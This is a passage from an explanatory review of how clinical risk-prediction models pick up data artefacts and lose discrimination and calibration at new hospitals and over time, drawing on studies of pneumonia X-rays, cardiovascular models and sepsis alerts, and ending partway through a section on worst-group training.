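The asthma rule is closest to the second row. If doctors had sent patients with asthma home, more of them would have died despite their low predicted risks, and the AUC would have fallen. The rule would therefore have been harmful but not self-fulfilling. It fits the theory only loosely, because the theory assumes that doctors previously treated all patients alike, and the asthma pattern probably arose because they did not.

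Calibration gives a clearer signal that something has changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed anyone's outcome. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. A loss of calibration can result from either harm or benefit. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of these patients will have one, and the model will seem to overestimate risk.

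They suggest that the same ambiguity could affect a 2021 evaluation of the first Epic Sepsis Model, since a lower AUC might partly reflect better care. The safest way to find out is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

### Tests that doctors order because they are worried

A treatment artefact hides how ill a patient would have been without care. Test orders instead add the doctor's judgement to the data. Doctors order more tests when a patient worries them, so a model can learn from the order as well as the result.

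In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. They also compared how accurately the timing of orders and the test results predicted survival for 174 tests, and timing was more accurate for 118 of them.

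The timing of a blood test is informative because hospital staff follow a daily routine. They usually collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, according to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. A sample taken at another time of day is more likely to come from a patient with alarming symptoms. The review also describes a 24-hour pattern in the blood glucose of critically ill patients, which researchers attributed to the body's internal clock. Later work found that at least part of the pattern arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

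Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict outcomes from what clinicians had decided to do, without the patients' measurements. They trained neural networks on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, which covered demographics, information available at admission, and charges from the first day. The networks had an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These figures are close to published results for models that use the full electronic record.

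This makes a high AUC poor evidence that a model has learned about the patient's physiology. It doesn't prove that the full-record models rely on clinicians' decisions, since two models can reach the same AUC using different information. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also found that networks trained on all patients did much worse among heart-attack patients than networks trained on heart-attack patients alone. They take this as a sign of how much the networks depended on the doctor's diagnosis.

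A model that relies on test orders would become less accurate if ordering habits changed. If a hospital starts giving every new patient the same set of blood tests, an order no longer shows that anyone is worried. Even if habits stay the same, a model that mostly repeats doctors' suspicions gives them little new information. The first Epic Sepsis Model's use of antibiotics as an input has the same weakness.

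The amount of data per patient also affects who gets into a study. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those whom anaesthetists had graded as severely ill (class 4 on a standard scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of results will therefore develop the model on unusually sick patients.

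More complex models can still have these problems. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, trained on sequences of blood tests. The paper lists testing frequency and clinical suspicion among its main sources of bias. A second network first fills in missing test values, but the prediction model can still partly detect which values were measured. The study therefore includes separate analyses to measure how much this contributed.

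### Marks left by hospitals and scanners

Images also contain artefacts, which can be hard for people to see. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used convolutional neural networks, the standard image models of that period. The problem applies to any method that learns from the same images and labels, although the AUCs from these experiments do not show how well current products perform.

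Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays. Of these, 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They then compared each network's AUC on held-out images from its own source with its AUC at the other sites:

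| Training images | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC at other sites |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The AUC fell in all five comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in three: NIH to Mount Sinai, Mount Sinai to NIH, and both to Indiana. The other two are not good evidence that performance held up, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the estimates there are very imprecise.

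The combined network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. These results were about the same as those of the networks trained on one source. Most of the apparent gain came from telling the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of NIH images, and Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data but only 20% of the other images. A model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

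A network trained to identify the hospital where an image was taken was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied particularly on the metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right, but most regions of the image, even on their own, contained information about the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided:

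| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out data from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the hospital's identity did not help prediction, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. With unequal rates, its score rose on in-distribution data and fell in Indiana. A developer who saw only the middle column would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana.

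Pooling data from several hospitals may help. In the first experiment, the network trained on both sources had a higher AUC in Indiana than either network trained on one source, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure that the difference was real.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can also learn misleading patterns. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% vs 32.8%). If the hospital swapped its scanners, a model that had learned to associate scanner type with pneumonia would raise its risk estimates for the wrong patients.

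The same equipment marker can be associated with more disease in one dataset and less in another. Staff usually bring portable scanners to patients who are too ill to move, and these scanners take the X-ray from front to back, so this view is generally associated with more disease. But in the Stanford dataset used in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020), pneumonia was recorded in 2.1% of front-to-back images and 3.9% of back-to-front ones. A network trained on those images could learn to predict a lower risk for the front-to-back view, and so underestimate the risk in hospitals where patients imaged this way are sicker.

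Janizek and colleagues also describe an earlier hip-fracture network that used patient characteristics, the scanner model and the hospital department. When its developers balanced the test set on these factors, the network did no better than chance.

### Treatment that shows in the image

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Many images labelled as pneumothorax come from patients who already have a drain, so a network can score well by detecting the drain. It may then miss a collapsed lung in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

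Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, tested this with networks trained on up to 24,000 images from Stanford's CheXpert dataset. Each test set had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the latter showed a drain. The AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax images showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. The gap was larger on NIH images, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66.

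Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised the AUC for patients with and without drains, but narrowed the gap between them on CheXpert images only from 0.10 to 0.08. Patients with drains may differ in other ways that make the collapsed lung easier to see, which weakens the comparison. Still, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite a similar gap in an earlier study of NIH images, where the AUC was 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without them.

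External validation does not reliably detect this artefact, because hospitals everywhere use chest drains and a network that detects drains can pass a test at another hospital. Testing the network separately on treated and untreated patients is more useful, but requires someone to label the drains. In this study, two data science students labelled them by hand.

Similar problems can arise from characteristics that no one has marked on the image. Jabbour and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and older patients with an AUC above 0.90. They then trained a network to diagnose heart failure, using data in which they had made the condition unusually common among patients over 63. Its AUC was 0.66 on test patients without that link between age and heart failure. A network trained to rely less on age reached 0.84, so the images contained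 enough information for a better diagnosis.

### Coding errors, filled-in values and leakage

Miscoding means the record contains the wrong value or diagnosis. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared automatically extracted pneumonia data with a carefully checked version. Errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the estimated death rate.

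Hospitals can also use different rules for labelling. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. This rule was looser than those at the other two sites and may account for part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia prevalence. A model trained on such labels partly learns when radiologists mention pneumonia. Held-out images are labelled by the same rule, so reproducing it improves the model's test score. Comparing the labels with a careful review of the patients would show where mentions of pneumonia differ from actual cases.

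Imputation means replacing a missing value with a substitute. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, the substitute for heart rate was 0, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it, and 91% of patients had a 0. No recorded heart rate was between 40 and 120. At a hospital that enters every measurement, most patients would fall in that range, where the model had no data to learn from. Blood urea was coded the same way, and the model predicted a lower risk for patients with a 0, probably because doctors had not tested people who looked well.

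Leakage means that a predictor contains information about the outcome that would not be available when a doctor needs the prediction. Suppose a model for detecting sepsis on arrival can use the diagnosis codes that staff enter when the patient leaves. It will do extremely well on held-out patients, because their records already contain those codes, and then fail on patients who have just arrived. External validation on old records from another hospital could miss the leak, because those records are also complete. Running the model on patients as they arrive, with only the data entered so far, would expose it.

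## How much performance has fallen at new hospitals and in later years

The largest collection of evidence on this question concerns heart disease. Researchers at Tufts Medical Center in Boston keep a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular prediction models published from 1990 to 2015. For their full report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, they first gathered the external validations already published in journals, then ran new ones on patients from clinical trials. Performance fell several times as much in the new validations as in the published ones.

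### Published validations of heart models

The search found 2,030 validations. The logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, had 94 of them, while 58% of the models had none. The median AUC was 0.73. Like van Amsterdam, the Tufts group measures loss of discrimination as the percentage fall in the part of the AUC above 0.5, and the median loss was 11%. In 19% of validations, the model did at least as well on the new patients as on the original ones.

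Losses were larger when the new patients differed more from those used to develop the model. Clinicians compared each pair of populations without knowing the model's original AUC. They called the new patients "closely related" if they came from a different period or place within the model's own dataset. They called patients from another dataset "related" if they found no clinically important differences in who the patients were or how researchers had recruited them, and "distantly related" if they found such differences. The median loss was 4% for closely related patients, 9% for related patients and 17% for distantly related patients.

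Some of this loss probably has little to do with new patients. The Tufts group checked the statistical methods behind 556 of the models and found at least one weakness in 95% of them, such as too few outcomes for the number of predictors or no correction for overfitting. Those models lost a median of 12%, compared with 0.9% for the 20 models with sound methods. An overfitted model starts with an inflated AUC, so part of its apparent fall corrects that inflation. Twenty models are too few to estimate how large that part is.

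Selective publication, by contrast, makes the losses look smaller. AUCs tended to be higher in validations that developers published in the same paper as their model than in validations by unconnected researchers, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other features of the studies. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that journals make selective reporting worse when they require an external validation in the paper that introduces a model, because researchers may then report only a setting where the model did well.

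Many of the validations were also small. The median one had 861 patients, 68 of whom had the outcome, while a common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.73 from a sample that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.80. A single small validation therefore can't show whether a model kept its discrimination or lost a quarter of it.

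Calibration is harder to judge from this literature because only 53% of the validations reported anything about it. Those that did most often reported a goodness-of-fit test, which doesn't measure how far off the predicted risks are. For 86% of the models in the registry, nobody had published any information on calibration in outside patients.

### New tests on trial patients

In the second exercise, the Tufts group tested 104 models on patients from 17 clinical trials (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022, *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*). Some models were tested on more than one trial, for a total of 158 tests. The median AUC was 0.76 in the original studies and 0.64 in the trials. The median loss of discrimination, measured as AUC above the 0.5 expected by chance, was 49%. The loss was 30% in related populations and 55% in distantly related ones.

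Calibration was also poor. The median calibration slope was 0.77 in related populations and 0.59 in distantly related ones, so the predictions were too extreme in both. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was half the average risk, or five percentage points in a population where 10% of patients have the outcome. The gap was about the same in related and distantly related populations, so similarity to the patients used to develop the model did not guarantee accurate predictions.

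The results varied a lot between conditions. The last three columns of the table give the share of tests in which using the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. This share depends on the risk at which doctors start treatment.

| Patients | Tests | Median loss of discrimination | Median calibration slope | Worse, threshold at half the average risk | Worse, threshold at the average risk | Worse, threshold at twice the average risk |
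|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or unstable angina | 28 | 24% | 0.84 | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| Acute heart failure | 14 | 40% | 0.87 | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| Chronic heart failure | 28 | 55% | 0.46 | 64% | 4% | 43% |
| At risk of heart disease | 88 | 60% | 0.62 | 66% | 8% | 50% |

Gulati and colleagues at Tufts could calculate both calibration and net benefit for 132 of the tests. In 83% of those, the model was worse than a simple policy at one or more of the three thresholds. When they considered every threshold from half to twice the average risk, the figure rose to 91% of models.

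A model's usefulness depends on the treatment threshold. If doctors treat anyone above half the average risk, treating everyone is already reasonable, and a model can improve on that only by identifying people who can safely go untreated. A model with a calibration slope well below 1 underestimates low risks, so it misses some people who need treatment. When the threshold is close to the average risk, even a rough ranking helps, and most of the models were useful at such thresholds.

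Gulati and colleagues use "harm" to mean any shortfall in net benefit, however small, and no doctor treated anyone on the basis of these predictions. The finding is still serious, because people often assume that a data-driven model must be better than using no model.

### How much of the loss is case mix

Trials admit a narrower range of patients than hospitals do, which lowers the AUC even for a correct model. To separate this effect from errors in the models, Gulati and colleagues used the model-based c statistic, which is the AUC a model would have in the new patients if its predictions were correct. They attribute about half of the overall loss to the difference in case mix. For the heart-attack models, case mix explained nearly all of the loss, since the expected AUC was 0.71 and the observed AUC was 0.70.

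How much of the loss came from case mix is uncertain. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* discusses the same study and attributes about a third of the loss to case mix. Even on the estimate that attributes more to case mix, the models lost around a quarter of their discrimination for other reasons, about twice the total loss in the published validations.

The trials also did not represent current practice. One began enrolling patients in 1975, long before the models in the registry were published. Another had recruited heart-attack patients who might already have left hospital, and fewer than half of them had received clot-dissolving drugs. When the Tufts group used that trial to test a model developed on patients who had all received those drugs, discrimination fell by 24%. The group could test only 15% of the 674 models it considered, usually because the trials had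 not recorded the variables the models needed.

Much of the potential harm came from miscalibration, and simple corrections reduced it considerably. Before any correction, 17% of the 132 tests showed no harm at any of the three thresholds. Adjusting the model's constant to fit the trial's outcome rate raised this to 40%, and also rescaling the coefficients raised it to 66%. Re-estimating every coefficient brought no further improvement. These corrections used outcome data from the trial patients, and a hospital adopting a new model may not have similar data for its own patients.

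### Between different kinds of hospital

Most heart models are short equations fitted to research data. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that runs on routine records. They used data on 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, the network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks.

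Five of the hospitals were academic and two were community hospitals. Models trained at the academic hospitals transferred to the community ones, but models trained at the community hospitals did not transfer well to the academic ones. When community-trained models were used at academic hospitals, the AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged patients die, fell by 0.26.

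Subasri and colleagues suggest that nursing-home patients may explain the asymmetry. By their counts, these patients made up about 1.8 times as large a share of admissions at the community hospitals as at the academic ones. Sample size may also contribute, since the community hospitals supplied fewer than half as many admissions. But it can't fully explain the asymmetry, because adding more community data to the training consistently made predictions worse at academic hospitals. The main paper gives no calibration results, so it is unclear whether the predicted risks held up any better between hospitals than the rankings did.

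Differences between hospitals can reduce performance far more than this. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes a model that predicts death in intensive care. The model had an AUC of 0.942 on MIMIC, the database used to train it. Without retraining, it reached 0.834 and 0.868 on two other intensive-care databases with similar patients and recording practices. On a database from Amsterdam, which differed most in both respects, the AUC was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers had checked that the inputs referred to the same clinical measurements in the same units, so a simple mix-up of units is unlikely to explain the result.

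Calibration also varied widely for the Wang model, which predicts death in hospital from covid-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was a respectable 0.77, but only 65 deaths occurred for every 100 the model predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.50. For a new group of patients, the 95% prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUC and 23 to 189 for deaths per 100 predicted. At a new hospital, the model could therefore overestimate deaths fourfold or underestimate them by nearly half, and the hospital would not know which in advance.

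Some models do generalise to new sites. The ISARIC model kept its AUC across UK regions. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, an analysis of 179 US hospitals, cites an earlier study which found that models predicting death generalised moderately across hospitals in one Canadian province. Each of these tests took place within a single health system, where patients and record-keeping differ less than between countries.

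### In later years

Models that stay at the same hospital can also perform worse over time, as patients, treatments and records change. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 studies of this in clinical medicine. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, while discrimination got worse in only three of the 12 that measured it.

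The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks from the counts. Guo and colleagues included only studies in which researchers had tried to fix the problem, which they are more likely to do when they have one. The 15 studies were not independent, since four had the same first author, and they had no common standard for how large a change counts as deterioration. All three cases of worse discrimination came from a single Boston hospital, where a change of record system was one of the causes. A review of this kind can't establish whether eight in ten hospitals would see the same pattern or far fewer.

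Two long-running examples make it easier to see why calibration tends to go first. In the first, researchers checked EuroSCORE against 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the figures:

| | Start of the period (2001) | End of the period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |

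The model overestimated deaths by a factor of 1.4 at the start of the period and 2.7 at the end. Its predictions rose partly because patients were getting older, but fewer died, probably because surgery and aftercare had improved. Better care lowered the risk for most patients without changing how they ranked by risk, and the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

Models that predict kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals also drifted. Researchers trained several kinds, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, on patients admitted in 2003 and tracked the models' performance until 2012. The AUCs stayed around 0.75, but every model, including the more flexible ones, increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

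### Delirium, sepsis and kidney injury through the pandemic

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for similar drift in newer models at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. Each hospital had more than 180,000 cases. At each one, they trained separate transformer models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on data up to 2017 or 2018, then tested them on each later year up to 2021.

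No AUC changed significantly between years, even during the pandemic. The largest fall was for delirium at Nürtingen, from 0.976 to 0.962. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis at Bad Oeynhausen, but was stable for kidney injury at both hospitals.

Calibration may have shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury because hospitals define the conditions differently. The kidney-injury labels came from fixed diagnostic criteria based on laboratory values, while the sepsis and delirium labels came from codes that staff enter at discharge, and coding habits change. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because sepsis and delirium were rarer. They reduced the size of the kidney-injury sample and, separately, its rate of disease, and calibration still did not shift. If coding is the cause, the model's predicted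 risks may have stayed accurate while the definition of the outcome changed.

The alert rates are more worrying than the AUCs. At Nürtingen, the share of cases with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had flagged every sepsis case, the share of alerts that were correct would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link it to a yearly increase in the number of observations recorded per patient.

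They found no significant change in net benefit and conclude that the models remained just as useful. That conclusion depends heavily on the threshold. The sepsis alert at Nürtingen went off at a predicted risk of about 2.7%, where 36 false alarms cancel out one true positive in the net benefit formula. Five extra false alarms per 100 patients therefore barely change net benefit, although they might matter to the nurses who have to respond. The calibration errors also appeared mainly at predicted risks far above the threshold, where they could not change who received an alert.

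The researchers measured these very high AUCs using predictions made at the end of the hospital stay, when the record was complete, because discharge codes do not say when a condition began. A doctor needs the warning days earlier. Many of the researchers also work for Dedalus, which sells hospital software. The study is reasonable evidence that rankings can stay stable for three or four years, but it provides little evidence of how good the early warnings were.

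Cabanillas Silva and colleagues mention that another hospital switched off a sepsis model after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues detected a shift in April 2020, during the first lockdown, but none over the pandemic as a whole. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests had a longer-lasting effect, lowering the AUC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12. An upgrade to a third test, for heart damage, caused no detectable shift.

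Subasri and colleagues also report that updating their model whenever they detected a data shift raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not updating it. This is hard to believe because an AUC can't exceed 1, so the model without updates must have scored 0.56 or less. The same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main disease groups they reported. The figure may be a misprint, and it would be unwise to use it to estimate how much the pandemic reduced performance.

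### Epic's sepsis model

The first Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a product that did much worse when outside researchers tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The pooled AUC in the 2026 review of Epic's tools was almost as low.

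The second version appears to be considerably better. The results that Wong and colleagues published in 2026 for Oregon Health & Science University allow a rough comparison, because sepsis was about as common there as in the Michigan study:

| | First version, Michigan | Second version, Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Stays or visits with sepsis | About 7% | 6.4% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% |
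| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 26% |
| All patients flagged | 18% | About 15% |

The second version found nearly twice the share of cases while flagging slightly fewer patients. The new model may not account for all of this improvement, because the hospitals, years and evaluation details differ. Wong and colleagues also chose each site's threshold to find 60% of cases, whereas Michigan had fixed its threshold in advance. About three in four flagged patients in Oregon still did not have sepsis. The AUC of 0.92 in Cleveland shows that the second version's performance still depends on where a hospital is and whom it treats.

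### Why no model stays validated

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a validation describes one place at one time, because patients and measurement practices differ between hospitals and change over time. Researchers who call a model "validated" because its AUC passed 0.7 or 0.8 somewhere are claiming more than they have tested. Results for the logistic EuroSCORE fit this argument, with AUCs ranging from 0.48 to 0.90 across 94 validations.

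Measurements can vary between clinicians more than expected. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on which clinician had examined them. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy and that some had asked more thoroughly than others. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on the same 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. More careful measurement at a new hospital can even make a model perform worse if it was trained on rougher measurements.

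Validation is useful even though it is never final. A model that has kept good discrimination and calibration in dozens of varied hospitals is a much safer choice than one with a single good result, although it could still perform poorly at the next hospital. The practical advice is to test a model locally before using it and to keep checking it afterwards.

Collecting enough cases takes time when the outcome is rare. At Nürtingen's sepsis rate, reaching the 100 to 200 cases that the rule of thumb requires would take 6,000 to 12,000 hospital stays, or roughly five to ten months of admissions.

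## Choosing robust models from data alone

A hospital that has to wait months to test a model on its own patients benefits from starting with one that is likely to perform well on them. Developers often train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that scores best on held-out patients. That score can be a poor predictor of robustness, even when the training data contain enough information to build a robust model.

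### Models with equal scores

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on in-distribution data but may behave differently elsewhere. A model that ignores a training-data artefact can then score as well as one that relies on it, but nothing in the procedure favours that model. The asthma case is a different problem because the misleading pattern improved predictions for held-out patients, so the most accurate models would contain it.

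Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a blood culture for every patient with a fever and for nobody else. Let x₁ be 1 for patients with a fever and x₂ be 1 for patients with a culture order. A logistic model of serious infection might be

log-odds = −3 + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the data determine only the sum b₁ + b₂. If the sum is 2, a model with b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 0 gives every patient at that hospital the same risk as one with b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 2. At a hospital that orders cultures for everyone, a patient without a fever has a predicted risk of 5% under the first model and 27% under the second.

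The random seed, a number that sets a neural network's starting values, can affect which of these models training produces. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same networks with different seeds and compared them on unfamiliar data.

One experiment used ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 standard test images. This difference remained after accounting for the extra noise expected from a smaller test set (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration curves for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different curves for the new type.

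The evidence from ten copies of a network for skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall. But only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

Their kidney-injury experiment is the most relevant to hospital records. It used data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The team trained 15 versions of a network that estimates, every six hours, the risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. They used five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit (the component that carries information from one time step to the next). On held-out data, the versions scored similarly, from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure based on the precision-recall curve.

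The team then altered the test records in ways that should matter little to a model of kidney physiology. They moved each patient's data to a different time of day, and in a second experiment they also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Since the timing and choice of blood tests partly reflect how worried staff are, these changes hid some of that information.

Performance fell and the versions' scores varied more, especially when the team made both changes. Of two versions that differed only in their random seed, one changed its predicted risks far more than the other, and most of their flipped decisions involved different patients and times. Part of the fall in performance may be legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carry some real information, but that would not explain why near-identical networks disagreed so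 much. A version trained without the time of day did equally well on in-distribution data, so the network did not need that information.

Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can replace another with little effect on the fit. The models performed similarly for British participants in the UK Biobank study, but their performance varied much more for participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the model that performed best for British participants was little better than picking one at random for "non-British" participants.

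A held-out score cannot identify the robust model, because the candidates differ in ways that do not show up when they are tested on in-distribution patients. Averaging the candidates may not help either, since the average includes models that generalise badly.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Developers with records from several hospitals can test candidate models on patients who differ from those in the training data. In leave-one-hospital-out validation, they leave each hospital out of training in turn and test every candidate on its patients, as the ISARIC group did with UK regions. They then choose the model that performs best across the left-out hospitals and retrain it on all the data.

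Training a network at one hospital and testing it at the other would have exposed the problem with the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals. Networks trained at one hospital did far worse at the other than the combined network did on its own held-out images. Those results may be too pessimistic, because each network was trained on only one hospital's images, but they would have given the developers reason not to rely on the combined network's score.

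Developers can also use the left-out sites to choose predictors. Ploddi and colleagues describe a method by de Jong and colleagues that selects predictors step by step, with a penalty for poor generalisability. They also describe work by Reps and colleagues, who trained a logistic regression on each of five healthcare databases, combined the models and tested the combinations on a database left out of training. Combining models improved discrimination on the unseen database, but calibration was still poor.

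The number of sites limits how much leave-one-hospital-out validation can show. Five databases provide only five examples of a new database, even if each contains millions of patients. The validation also tests a training procedure, and the final model comes from a new run of that procedure. When the model is underspecified, different seeds can produce models with different weaknesses, so good average results do not guarantee that the final one is robust. Developers can check this by retraining with several seeds and holding out one hospital to test the model they intend to use.

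### Adding noise to the test data

Developers with data from only one hospital can instead alter the test data. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, propose a method for choosing between models with similar scores on small datasets. It has four steps:

1. Make several noisy copies of the validation data, with each patient appearing equally often. Add a small random amount to each numerical value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Occasionally switch a categorical value to another category, and move an ordered one mostly to nearby levels.
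2. Leave the outcomes unchanged. Random errors in the outcomes would penalise the best models most, because those models had more correct predictions to lose.
3. Score every model on every noisy copy, without retraining.
4. Summarise each model's scores with a cautious figure, such as the 25th percentile, and choose the model with the highest.

If one model scores 0.80 on the original data but has a 25th-percentile score of 0.70 on the noisy copies, and another has scores of 0.79 and 0.77, this method selects the second.

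Zhang and colleagues compared their noise method with ordinary selection on a single validation set, using public data on cervical and breast cancer. One measure was the number of true cases found, relative to choosing patients at random, when staff can act on only a limited share of patients. With capacity for 10% of patients, the noise method chose the better model in 60% of comparisons on the cervical data, ordinary selection did so in 27%, and the rest were ties. On the breast cancer data, the figures were 52% and 20%, but the two methods performed equally well with capacity for half the patients or more.

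These results use the noise level that gave the method its largest advantage, which was 0.01 for the cervical data and 0.2 to 0.3 for the breast data. For another performance measure, the best level on the cervical data was one millionth, which makes it doubtful that robustness to noise explains the advantage there. A developer would have to choose the level in advance, and Zhang and colleagues say this may require experts who know how much clinical measurements vary. The test patients also appear to come from the same datasets as the training patients, so the experiments do not show that the chosen models work better at another hospital.

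Adding random noise can simulate measurement error, but it is unlikely to simulate a change in how a hospital orders tests. The kidney-injury experiment was more informative about artefacts because D'Amour and colleagues knew which parts of the record reflected hospital routine and altered those.

### Training for the worst group or for invariance

The methods so far choose between finished models. Others change what the model learns. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so a large hospital counts for more than a small one. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error in whichever group the model currently serves worst. If R_g(f) is the average error of model f among patients in group g, the aim is to find the model that minimises

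max over g of R_g(f)

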